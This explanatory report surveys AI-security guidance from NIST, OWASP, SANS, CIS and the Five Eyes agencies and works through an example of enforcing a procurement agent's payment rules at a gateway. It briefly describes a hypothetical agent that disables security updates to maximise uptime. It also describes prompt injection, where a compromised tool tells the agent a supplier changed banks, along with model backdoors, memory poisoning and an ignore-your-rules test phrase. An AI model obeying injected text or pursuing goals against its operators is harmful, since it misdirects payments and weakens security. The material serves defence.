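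## Why do practitioners say the guidance does not tell them what to do?

Practitioners complain that guidance on AI security describes goals without telling them which setting to change or how to check that the change worked. The complaint is largely accurate for AI agents. It is weaker for ordinary faults, because many of the faults behind recent AI incidents have well-known remedies.

### Four levels of guidance

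Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. Advice on limiting the agent's access can come at four levels.

| Level | What the team learns | For the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What state to reach | The agent has only the access it needs |
| Control | Which measure achieves it | The agent has its own account, which can only read order records |
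| Configuration | Which settings implement it | The account can read the order-status table for the logged-in customer and nothing else, and its key expires after 15 minutes |
| Test | How to show that it works | Use the agent's key to request another customer's order, a card number and a refund; all three requests must fail |

Outcomes and controls can apply to almost any organisation, but configurations depend on the database product and on how the organisation has arranged its tables. If a national standards body published exact settings for one product, they would help only that product's customers, and the next update could make them wrong. Some gap between official guidance and daily work is therefore unavoidable, and vendors are better placed than standards bodies to close it for their own products.

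Tests are easier to share than configurations because the same test can work with any database. For example, a security team can log in with an agent's key and try something the agent isn't allowed to do.

### Where the main documents stand

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists outcomes for organisations to achieve under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). It covers the responsible use of AI in general and refers readers to other NIST frameworks for cyber security.

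The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is also organised by outcome. It applies each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three subjects, only one of which is securing an organisation's own AI. That makes more than 300 entries. A typical entry has a priority rating, some text on what AI changes and a list of references.

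NIST's control overlays should apply more directly to daily work. They draw on SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, explains how they apply and can suggest values for the blanks. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

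MITRE ATLAS is mainly a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems, so it doesn't fit on the scale. A team can use it to decide what to test for. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, reviewed ATLAS and other frameworks in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a paper for security staff. CoSAI credits ATLAS with documenting more than 80 attack techniques but finds that defenders struggle to turn them into protective measures.

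OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has a top ten for applications built on language models. The list mostly offers controls, with some examples that are close to configurations. CoSAI considers the list successful because OWASP prioritized usable advice over complete coverage, but finds that it fits poorly with how large companies manage risk.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's internal processes, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. An auditor could certify a company without testing whether its agents can be misused. The baseline security requirements for AI systems from ETSI, the European standards body, are mostly controls.

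### Least privilege in four texts

These publishers would all agree that an agent should have only the access it needs, but their advice differs in how much work it leaves to the company's security team.

The Cybersecurity Framework, on which the draft profile is based, includes the outcome that an organisation should set access permissions in a policy, enforce and review them, and follow least privilege. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (May 2026), written for an online working session on agents, proposes more detail. Each agent would get a unique identity and the minimum access it needs, for a limited time or only while it performs a task. The organisation would give it short-lived keys and replace permanent ones where possible.

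These are sensible controls, but NIST offered them as examples for discussion and has not adopted them. They also leave the hardest decisions open. A key that lasts 15 minutes and one that lasts a week could both count as "short-lived", although a thief could do far more with the week-long key.

The overlay outline that NIST (2026) issued in January covers the same requirement under control AC-06, Least Privilege. It adds a paragraph to the catalogue entry explaining that organisations should identify the minimum access rights for users, services, models and data pipelines, consider giving each service its own identity, and restrict service accounts to specific datasets and computing resources. NIST wrote the outline for predictive AI, and its two use cases are forecasting equipment failures and screening CVs. The outline mentions agents only as an example of a non-human identity, so the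 shop's team would have to work out how the paragraph applies to an agent that chooses its own tool calls.

The outline gives 11 controls as examples. All 11 have added explanation, but only one, on scanning for weaknesses, has a suggested value for a blank. The suggestion is to scan at deployment, after significant changes, and at "organization-defined intervals", which still leaves the organisation to choose the interval.

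The outline contains no test of least privilege. NIST publishes a companion catalogue of assessment procedures, which include examining records, interviewing staff and testing the mechanisms that enforce the control. But the catalogue predates today's agents and doesn't suggest which forbidden requests to try with an agent's key.

OWASP's guidance comes closest to telling practitioners what to do. Its entry on "excessive agency" includes the example of an agent that recommends products to customers. The agent may only need to read the products table, so OWASP advises using database permissions to stop it from opening other tables or changing records. A developer could turn that advice into settings in an afternoon. But the team still has to write the test, and real agents often need to do more than read one table.

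CoSAI advises companies to create "specialized privilege tiers" for agents according to their duties and the data they use. Although CoSAI criticizes guidance that leaves out implementation, its own paper does not specify how many tiers to create or what each should allow.

The shop could follow all four texts in good faith and still give its agent a key that can issue refunds, because someone thought the agent needed it. Testing the agent against a short list of requests that an order agent must not be able to complete would expose the mistake before a customer or an attacker did.

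### NIST's unfinished work

NIST held its first workshop on the profile in April 2025 and afterwards reported strong demand from federal agencies and private companies for practical implementation guidelines. On 14 August it published a concept paper for the overlays. The announcement, *NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, presented them as a response to what the workshop's participants had said.

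The draft profile followed on 16 December 2025. By the end of the comment period on 30 January 2026, NIST had received more than 1,400 comments, including those from a second workshop. It held three online sessions in April and May to discuss possible changes.

In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The December 2025 version was only a preliminary draft, and the next will be what NIST calls the initial public draft. Even the report on the April 2025 workshop, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), took 16 months to come out.

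The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it set a new target of the third quarter, which ended in June. In early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed the concept paper and the January outline but no public draft or finished overlay.

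NIST plans to release the overlay for agents last, after those for predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. It aims to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources. A company that deployed an agent when the concept paper came out could therefore wait about two years for the final text.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the presidential order on "super intelligence". It did not update earlier documents, so anyone looking for the overlays now has to search for both names.

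Part of this delay occurs because NIST consults widely, and 1,400 comments take time to read. Companies and agencies may be more willing to adopt guidance they helped write, but meanwhile they are connecting agents to their systems without it.

### What practitioners asked for

At the January 2026 workshop, participants told NIST they needed implementation-level resources, especially for smaller organisations and those overwhelmed by the arrival of AI. Participants also asked NIST not to make the profile too specific, because detailed content would soon be out of date. NIST doesn't report how many people made each request, or whether the same people made both.

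NIST can meet these requests together by putting the lasting goals in one document and the details in another that it revises often. It planned the profile and the overlays roughly this way, so without the overlays, practitioners have only the general guidance.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the last of the spring sessions reports that commenters on the draft wanted concrete references to standards and tools, not just generic mentions of supply-chain risk. Some asked for a worked case study of a real attack on an AI supply chain, which NIST considered outside the profile's scope. Others wanted a version they could sort, filter and load into their own software, and NIST proposed an Excel workbook. A workbook would make the entries on access easier to find, but it would not change the advice in them.

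Commenters also objected that a recurring phrase in the draft, "standard cybersecurity practices apply", was ambiguous. NIST used it where it saw nothing specific to AI. Encrypting a stored model, for example, is no different from encrypting any other stored file. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for things like agents' privileges and tests of recovery after an incident. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first session, NIST instead preferred to write that it had identified no AI-specific considerations. That is clearer about what NIST found, but the reader still doesn't learn which ordinary practice to apply.

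Commenters also disagreed about how to cover AI agents. Some wanted a separate section, while NIST preferred to keep the existing structure and add examples to selected entries. In a comment published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two industry groups asked NIST to explain the risks of agents more clearly under each part of the framework, without overburdening organisations that use agents.

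CoSAI makes the broadest complaint, that moving from frameworks to implementation is the most pressing challenge for organisations. It concludes that they need "translation layers that don't yet exist". It says some guidance is written for boards ("establish AI governance") and some for engineers ("implement gradient masking"), and security teams have to improvise everything in between.

The second example, gradient masking, is badly chosen. It hides from an attacker how small changes to an input affect a model's answer, and researchers showed in 2018 that many such defences were easy to break. A company that rents a language model from a provider couldn't apply it anyway. The example does show, however, that a team without a machine-learning specialist may not know which technical advice to ignore.

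CoSAI's contributors include staff at Google, Amazon, IBM and Cisco, who know the subject well and whose employers sell security products. The paper reports no survey or interviews to support its judgments of the frameworks.

### How a resource hub came first

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) seem to offer firmer evidence in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked experts which projects would do most for AI security, and a hub of trusted tools, guidance and training materials came first for cost-effectiveness.

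They began with five interviews, from 30 invitations, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing efforts with the same aim. The formula was:

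Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The hub's cost-effectiveness score of 2.29 was the highest of any project, but its importance score of 8.75 was the lowest of the 20 projects for which Gekker and colleagues published full figures. It came first because the experts thought it would be easy and the researchers found little existing work. A permission framework for AI agents, which would address the least-privilege problem directly, ranked third for importance with 46.00 but scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. The published scores imply that the formula's denominator was about 4 for the hub and 1,500 for the permission framework.

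The hub's first place also depends on one expert's rating. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counted as much as ten 4s. The hub's published average and spread are possible only if 12 experts rated it and exactly one gave it a 5. The other 11 ratings averaged about 0.5 on the converted scale. Without the 5, the hub's cost-effectiveness would fall from 2.29 to about 0.12, and the hub would drop out of the top ten.

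Other projects' scores also rely on a few top ratings, so this weakness of the method is not specific to the hub. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgement. They also disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from their recommendations, such as the second-ranked one, on standards for staged attacks. The hub is not among their examples. RAND, the research organisation where several of them work, had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

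The agenda is mainly about the most advanced AI and the laboratories that build it. Several of its priorities, such as deterring foreign governments from stealing models, have little to do with a shop's order agent. The agenda shows that some informed people want better-organised guidance, but it is poor evidence that this is what ordinary security teams need most.

People who attend a NIST workshop or comment on a draft have chosen to take part, and they probably care more about guidance than most. None of the workshops, comment rounds or expert ratings followed security staff through a real deployment to see where they got stuck. An interview study could find out by asking staff to describe the last agent they reviewed, which documents they opened and what they did when those documents didn't answer their questions.

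### Is guidance what teams lack?

Security teams arguably have too much guidance. CoSAI itself wants frameworks to converge and warns against producing more. It points out that teams lose time reconciling terms when two frameworks overlap. An MIT risk catalogue in its review lists more than 1,000 AI risks, with little advice on reducing them.

NIST's overlay outline has the same tendency. Besides its 11 worked examples, it lists 48 other controls that the finished overlay might include, including automatic voltage control for power equipment. NIST also assumes that an organisation has already implemented the government's moderate-impact baseline, which has nearly 300 controls. It asked reviewers whether this assumption was reasonable. It clearly isn't for a small business whose office manager looks after cyber security.

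Even the proposed hub supports this view. Gekker and colleagues say its main value is selecting the resources practitioners actually use, and noting what each one is good for and when someone last checked it. They would include a short "Start here" section for software developers. One or a few people could run the first version, which would mostly point to existing material.

A team that has found the right document still needs to know where to begin. The draft profile used ratings to show this: 1 for high priority, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". The last label confused people because a foundation usually comes first, and NIST had to explain that "foundational" did not mean low priority. According to NIST, commenters asked for better terms, clearer definitions, another level and an explanation of how NIST had chosen the ratings, but NIST preferred to remove the ratings.

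The guidance does not rate its entries because priorities differ between a hospital and a retailer and change as AI changes. A low rating could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs. These are fair reasons for a document that has to serve everyone. But a team of two facing more than 300 entries needs even an imperfect order of work, and without ratings it would have to look elsewhere, for example to SANS, the Five Eyes agencies or the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit.

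Authority is harder for guidance to supply than detail or priorities. An analyst at the shop might discover, two days before launch, that the agent's key can issue refunds. Even if the analyst knows how to fix the problem, the product manager can refuse to delay, and no overlay would change that. NIST has proposed linking each outcome in the profile to a role, such as AI developer or deployer, so that an organisation can show that somebody is responsible for every activity. NIST recognises that this might add complexity. Being responsible for an agent's access also doesn't necessarily give a person the power to stop its launch.

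Past incidents mostly support the sceptics of new guidance. DeepSeek left a database without a login, a fault it could have recognised without an AI framework. Companies could already restrict outside applications long before a Vercel employee clicked "Allow All". In such cases, someone had to notice the fault and have the time and authority to correct it.

Agents are different because even a competent team with full authority can be unsure how much access to grant them. The published guidance offers few settings to copy and hardly any tests to run. Nobody has measured how much harm this gap causes.

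A company could test whether a team lacks instructions by giving it a ready-made configuration and a list of forbidden requests for an agent already in use. If the team removes the agent's excess permissions within a week, it lacked instructions. If the permissions are unchanged after a month, the company should ask who has the power to change them.

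## What do the practical control sets ask defenders to do?

NIST's overlays remain unfinished, but security teams can already use three other sets of instructions. SANS published version 1.3 of its Critical AI Security Guidelines in December 2025, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) released three guides in April 2026, and the Five Eyes agencies issued their guidance on agents in May. All three recommend that something other than the model decide what an AI system may do, and all three include changes an administrator could make in a day. They offer less guidance on what to do first, how strict to make a limit and how to check that it works.

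### How six SANS categories became eight

When the SANS Institute announced its guidelines in early 2025, it named six areas: access controls, data protection, deployment strategies, inference security (protecting a model while it answers requests), monitoring, and governance, risk and compliance. *Draft*, version 1.1 of the guidelines by Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, kept those six. Version 1.2 added advice on responding to incidents, according to a review in the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

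Version 1.3 rearranges the controls into eight categories to match the OWASP AI Exchange, a free online reference of more than 300 pages. This version merges access controls with most of data protection, since the two often overlap, and makes data minimisation a category of its own. It also breaks up the chapters on deployment and inference, moving their advice mostly to supply chain, data and model engineering, limits on model behaviour, and input and output handling.

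Each topic now links to the matching pages of the Exchange for more detail. But version 1.3 leaves out some of the draft's plainest instructions. The draft told teams not to write secret keys into an application's code, to keep internal model interfaces off the public internet and to protect audit logs, which may contain sensitive data. Version 1.3 says only that keys "should be properly managed".

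### What SANS asks for

The table gives the most concrete instruction that Abugharbia and colleagues offer in each category of version 1.3.

| Category | Instruction | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controls | Make a public application prove its identity to the AI system behind it | Strangers send requests straight to the model |
| Data minimisation | Keep confidential information out of prompts | Someone who obtains the prompts learns business secrets or personal details |
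| Supply chain | Keep checked models in an internal library for developers | A downloaded model contains malicious code or a hidden trigger |
| Data and model engineering | Include hostile inputs in the training data | Specially designed inputs fool the model |
| Limits on model behaviour | Apply access lists in the system that retrieves documents | An assistant shows people files they may not open |
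| Input and output handling | Filter the prompt again after adding retrieved documents | A document carries hidden instructions |
| Monitoring | Turn on access logs by default and look for sudden spikes in use | Nobody notices abuse |
| Governance, risk and compliance | Regularly stage attacks on document stores, interfaces and connected systems | Ordinary faults stay open |

The instruction on access lists is the most useful of these. In the draft's example, one assistant answers questions from both employees and customers, and employees are allowed to see more documents. The draft recommends that the retrieval system check each document against an access list, so that the model never receives a document the customer isn't allowed to see, rather than relying on the model to withhold it. A team could start on this right away if its files have correct permissions and its search product can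 read those permissions. It could test the result by using a customer's account to ask about an internal document.

"Manually red team all imported models" is much harder to follow. To red team a model is to stage attacks on it, and SANS doesn't specify which attacks to try, how many, or what result should rule a model out. SANS also warns of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried 1,000 a day would need more than two million years to try them all. Manual testing can still expose careless faults, but a model that passes may still have a backdoor.

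Malicious code in a model's packaging is easier to manage. It runs when somebody unpacks or loads the model, so scanning software can look for it beforehand. Neither version of the guidelines recommends such a scan.

Most companies can skip much of the data and model engineering category, because they rent a model and cannot retrain it. SANS does not mark which advice applies to them, but the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* makes a company that uses a hosted model responsible for its own application, prompts, retrieved data, accounts, tool permissions, handling of outputs and monitoring. The supplier runs the model.

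SANS advises against giving an agent several tools, but an agent that handles refunds needs one tool to look up the order and another to pay the customer. Splitting the job between two agents would satisfy the rule, but the paying agent would then have to trust whatever the other one sent it. A more workable reading is that an agent should have as few tools as its task needs.

The paper also recommends that a person approve "high-stakes" decisions, which it doesn't define, and that agents pass a decision to a person when their confidence falls below a threshold. It suggests no figure for the threshold, and any figure would be risky because a model can be confident and wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that developers typically train models to produce answers people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of what they know. They also want agents to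 stop when uncertain, but they add a safer rule that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. A shop could require approval for every refund above $100, however sure the agent is.

### Three guides from the Center for Internet Security

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes 18 general security controls that many companies use, from listing their equipment to testing their defences. *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides* (2026) introduces three guides that apply those controls to language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects agents to tools. CIS wrote the guides with two security vendors. A team that already works through the 18 controls can add AI to its existing list of tasks.

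For language models, the Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* recommends fixing the version of each model in use, because a provider's silent update can change how a model behaves after the company has tested it. It also recommends keeping a register of models and setting rules for how long to keep prompts and logs. Its advice to treat all inputs as untrusted seems to conflict with its advice to govern retrieved documents as a "high-trust input channel". CIS presumably means that models tend to treat retrieved documents as reliable, so a company should control who can add them.

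In *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, CIS asks defenders to keep a list of approved tools, check identity on every tool call and require a person to approve high-impact actions. It also asks them to use fixed rules, rather than another model, to assess each action before it runs. CIS treats an agent's memory as sensitive because notes saved during one task can change what the agent does in the next. An attacker who gets a false note into that memory could influence the agent long after the message that carried it is gone.

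The advice on MCP, summarised in the Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, comes closest to specifying actual settings. One item is to restrict the addresses on which an MCP server accepts connections. A developer running a server on a laptop can usually limit it to programs on that laptop with one line of configuration, which blocks everyone else on the office network. Another is to check the Origin header, which browsers attach to a request to show which website it came from. Without that check, a malicious web page open on the same laptop might be able to send commands to the server.

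CIS also wants companies to block new capabilities until someone approves them. However, TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* reports that Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, automatically passes on changes that a connected server makes to its tools. If the server adds a "delete record" tool, the agent could get it before anyone approves it. A company that follows CIS would need a gateway or a setting that holds the new tool back.

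Watching for new capabilities would probably not have caught the malicious version of the postmark-mcp package, because its developer hid the code that copied emails inside an existing function and did not need to change the list of tools. The Five Eyes agencies recommend approving specific versions of each tool, which would have kept the malicious version out unless someone approved it. A reviewer might still have missed the single added line and approved that version.

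An unofficial website, *CIS Safeguards for AI Tooling*, shows how much work a team has to add to the guides. Its unnamed publisher used Anthropic's model Claude to write instructions for 15 products. The site quotes the language-model guide on safeguard 16.10, under which ordinary program logic, never the model, must decide whether to authorise an action. For a gateway, the site breaks this into six steps and estimates that they take 6 to 10 hours. The estimate looks low because it assumes that the company has already installed a gateway and listed the AI tools that use it, and because the sixth step is a trial with weekly checks for false alarms.

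The site also supplies a test in which the team sends a message telling the model to ignore its rules, and the gateway should reject it. Passing only shows that a filter recognises a well-known attack phrase. To test authorisation, the team should have the model request a tool outside its approved list and check that the gateway refuses.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups:

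- Privilege risks come from excessive access, as with the procurement agent that an attacker used to approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks include permission checks that run only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to maximise uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents. One agent invents an answer, the next accepts it as true, and the error spreads.
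- Accountability risks appear afterwards, when several agents have contributed to a wrong payment and nobody can tell from the logs which one caused it.

The agencies then list more than 100 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and name the intended audience for each stage. A company that buys a finished agent can turn the advice on design and development into questions for the supplier, leaving it about 60 practices to carry out itself.

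At the design stage, the agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity and a place in a register of approved agents. The system should refuse any agent or key that is not in the register. Developers should also prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and should be able to return an agent to an earlier version that worked. These controls are good for a buyer to ask about because the supplier can demonstrate them.

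The agencies recommend deploying agents with little access and adding more in stages. They also advise running agents where they cannot write to logs. That would have stopped the patching agent in their example from deleting the firewall's records, whatever the insider asked for. An administrator may be able to remove the permission in minutes, and can then check the change by using the agent's account to try to delete a harmless test entry.

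Once an agent is running, the agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data outside the company's network (network egress). Requiring approval for outbound data is reasonable for an agent that handles payroll, but an agent that searches the web sends data out with every query. Staff who had to approve hundreds of queries a day would soon stop reading them.

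Other practices would be difficult to carry out. The agencies suggest scoring how far to trust each agent but offer no scale. They also recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, which a company that rents its model may be unable to see in full. For actions of moderate risk, they suggest requiring several agents to agree. If an attack succeeds against each of three agents 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, it succeeds against all three about once in 8,000 attempts. But if the three run on the same model and read the same malicious email, they will often make the same mistake, and the attack could succeed against all three close to 5% of the time. A fixed spending limit would be simpler and wouldn't depend on the agents' judgment.

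An appendix lists 18 prerequisites for using agents. Most are ordinary good practice, such as strong authentication, a tested incident plan and credentials that expire when a job ends. One prerequisite is to include only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". Taken literally, this would rule out every agent, because the agencies say elsewhere that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment.

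### Order, thresholds, cost and tests

SANS lists its eight categories without saying where to begin. CIS does better by sorting its safeguards into three implementation groups, starting with a basic set for organisations with few resources. Sander (2026), in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, reports that the new guides use these groups throughout and advises starting with Controls 1 and 2, which here means listing all models, agents, MCP connections and credentials. Many companies need such a list. In a Cloud Security Alliance study cited by TechInformed, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. But an inventory can take months, and a team that already knows of an agent that can approve payments should restrict it before looking for others.

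The groups can also leave small firms without important protection. According to the unofficial website, safeguard 16.10 belongs only to the second and third groups. A small company that stops after the basic group would therefore miss the instruction to keep authorisation away from the model, even if its only agent can issue refunds.

In July, CIS added the *CIS Controls v8.1.2 AI Security Guidance Workbook* (2026), a spreadsheet where a team can match safeguards to its systems, name an owner for each and track progress. This is close to what commenters asked NIST for, and it should help a team that has agreed on its priorities.

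For a single project, Lee's *Securing AI in 2025*, from SANS, recommends deploying AI in non-critical systems first and expanding as security controls mature. The agencies give similar advice for agents. This order is sensible, but neither SANS nor the agencies say what an agent must achieve before it gets more access.

A company could set its own threshold with simple statistics. If an agent completes 1,000 similar tasks without a forbidden action, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks). At 500 tasks a day, that rate would mean one or two forbidden actions daily, which may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies but not for one that changes bank details. The calculation also covers only ordinary work, since an attacker would choose unusual inputs that make the agent fail.

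Neither SANS nor the agencies estimate how much time or money it would take to follow any of their advice. If red teaming a model took two days and a company imported 30 models a year, the work would take 60 days, or about a quarter of one employee's working year. A manager who knew that might import fewer models, which would also be safer.

The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. That is fair for an agent's behaviour as a whole, but individual limits are much easier to test. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is a separate checklist for verifying AI applications, with three levels of strictness. The SANS guidelines do not mention it, so a team that relies on them alone could miss the document it needs to check its work.

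### Who wrote the advice

At least eight of the 24 people who wrote version 1.3 of the SANS guidelines work for companies that sell security products or services, including Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and HiddenLayer. The document also ends with a page advertising SANS courses on industrial systems. Vendor staff are worth including because they see many customers' systems and know where they fail, but they also have a reason to favour problems their employers can solve.

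The CIS guides have a closer commercial link. Sander works for Astrix Security, which protects agents' keys and accounts, and names Astrix as principal author of the guides on language models and agents. The other partner, Cequence Security, sells a gateway that controls agents' access to tools. In *CIS MCP Security Guide*, Dasher (2026), Cequence's head of marketing, matches the gateway's features one by one to the guide's recommendations and says the gateway "operationalizes" them. One feature turns a plain-English description of an agent's job into a set of permissions, but a customer would still need somebody to check that the permissions are not too broad.

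The Five Eyes agencies, which don't sell gateways, also recommend checking identity and permission on every request. A company can follow this advice without buying a particular product, because a database or mail server it already owns may be able to make these checks.

Commercial interest is more likely to affect what a control set leaves out. Removing a tool, withholding a document or not using an agent at all are often the cheapest measures, and vendors earn little from them. SANS and the agencies do recommend some measures of this kind. But the agencies have their own bias toward caution, because they get blamed for breaches and rarely for the time a company could have saved by using AI.

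The agreement between the sets is also not fully independent. Rob van der Veer, who founded the OWASP AI Exchange, and Chris Cochran, who leads its work on agents, are both SANS authors. The Five Eyes agencies direct readers to OWASP's lists. When all of them recommend least privilege, the advice comes partly from the same group of experts, who drew on decades of experience with ordinary software and much less with agents.

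## How does a written rule become one that the system enforces?

To enforce a written rule, a company has to turn it into conditions that software can check, put the check where every relevant request must pass, and block any way around it. The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance is a good example because it can spend money and almost every part of its set-up is wrong.

### The agent as deployed

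The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers by itself. In the scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to approve payments. The company had checked the agent's permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents had gradually come to rely on its outputs.

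The agencies do not specify the tool, but it could be a delivery tracker that runs with the agent's own key. The attacker could then use that key without involving the model, or make the tracker return text that misleads the model. A prompt filter could help only against the misleading text.

Suppose also that the company has a written rule that the agent may pay an invoice of up to $10,000 if the invoice matches an order, the money goes to the supplier's account on file and someone in finance has approved the payment. The agent may pay no more than $25,000 a day in total. Nothing in the deployed system checks these conditions or limits. The names and amounts in the rest of the example are also hypothetical.

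### An identity of its own

The company first gives the agent and the tracker separate accounts. The tracker's account can only look up deliveries, so an attacker who takes it over can no longer use it to approve a payment.

The agent then requests a new key for each task. An identity service issues one that lists the permitted actions and expires after 15 minutes. If a thief copies the key at a random moment, it will work for another seven and a half minutes on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody replaces it. The short lifetime does not protect against an attacker who controls the agent, because that attacker can keep requesting new keys.

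Each request must also carry the identity of the person the agent is working for. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, advise that an agent should never have more access than its user, and should have less where possible. The system allows only what both the user and the agent may do. If a buyer can open contracts and personnel files, and the agent can open contracts and invoices, the agent can open only contracts when it works for that buyer. This limit prevents the confused deputy problem, provided that the system takes the buyer's identity from the login, because a name that the model writes into a request could come from an attacker.

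When an agent runs an overnight job, there is no user whose permissions could limit the agent's. The company should give each such job a named owner and its own small set of permissions.

Official guidance on this is at an early stage. On its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE, NIST's centre for applied cyber security, was still asking for comments in November 2026 on the scope of a possible project.

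### A check outside the model

The agent's tool calls now go to a gateway, which is the enforcement point. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial example. The gateway intercepts each call, checks it against rules stored outside the agent's code, and allows or refuses it. Persuasive text has no effect on a rule that compares account numbers and amounts.

The company also sets its finance system to accept the agent's payments only from the gateway and deletes the agent's old key. If that key still worked, an attacker could use it to bypass the gateway.

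In pseudocode, the company's rule looks like this:

```
refuse every request unless a rule allows it

allow pay_invoice if
    the agent is "procurement-agent" and its key is current
    and the requester may ask for payments
    and the invoice matches an open order
    and the account = the supplier's account in the register
    and the amount <= 10,000
    and today's paid and pending total + the amount <= 25,000
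    and someone in finance, other than the requester,
        has approved this invoice, account and amount
    and no earlier request has used that approval

always refuse change_contract, change_supplier_account, delete_log

record every decision
```

The policy refuses by default, so a payment waits if the gateway cannot reach the supplier register. Cedar, the policy language AWS uses for its gateway, also refuses by default, and a matching ban overrides any permission. The bans near the end of the policy would therefore hold even if a colleague later added a careless permission.

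Translating a written rule into code can introduce errors. In one example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the rule lets a tool refund "$500 or less", but the code allows only amounts under $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing from the tool. In another, users with the permission "payment:process" may transfer less than $10,000, but the code accepts any permission whose name contains "payment:process". It would therefore also accept "payment:process:view", which a company might give to staff who should only look at payments.

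AWS also offers a tool that writes policies from plain English and checks them for faults, such as being too permissive or impossible to satisfy. These checks are less likely to catch code that uses "under" where the author meant "up to", because both versions are reasonable policies.

A few tests would expose such mistakes. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) generate at least one case that follows each rule and at least one that breaks it, and add cases on either side of any numerical limit. For the company's limit on single payments, the tests would be payments of $9,999.99, $10,000.00 and $10,000.01, and only the last should fail.

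The data that a rule depends on needs testing too. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The procurement rule would have a similar weakness if it looked up suppliers by name, so the company should use supplier numbers instead.

### One request allowed and one refused

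A warehouse manager asks the agent to pay Hartwell Packaging's invoice for $6,200. The agent finds the invoice and the order, and sends the gateway a tool call with the supplier, account and amount. The payment meets every condition except approval, so the gateway blocks the call for now and queues the payment for the finance team.

A finance employee opens the queue and sees the order, the amount and the account number from the supplier register. These details come from company records, not from the agent's summary, which could be wrong. The employee approves the payment, and the agent submits it again. The agent has already paid $14,000 that day, so the new total would be $20,200, which is under the limit. The gateway allows the payment and marks the approval as used.

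The next week, Hartwell sends another invoice for $6,200. An attacker now controls the delivery tracker, which returns the delivery status followed by a sentence saying that Hartwell has changed banks. The model treats this as true and issues a tool call with the new account number. The gateway compares that number with the one in the register, finds that they differ and blocks the call, so the request never reaches finance.

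The attacker could try to make the agent change the register first, but the gateway always blocks that call. The attacker would then have to persuade an employee to update Hartwell's bank details, a fraud that companies faced long before AI. The usual defence is to phone the supplier on a number already on file.

The gateway would keep these records:

| | First invoice | Second invoice |
|---|---|---|
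| Requester | Warehouse manager | Warehouse manager |
| Agent | procurement-agent | procurement-agent |
| Request | Pay Hartwell $6,200, account ending 381 | Pay Hartwell $6,200, account ending 907 |
| Material the agent read | Invoice, order | Invoice, order, delivery tracker |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |
| Reason | All conditions met, finance approval attached | Account differs from register |

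*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a similar minimum record for document searches, which includes the version of each source and a code for the reason. The list of material matters most to an investigator here because it points to the tracker, which the original system's log would not have done.

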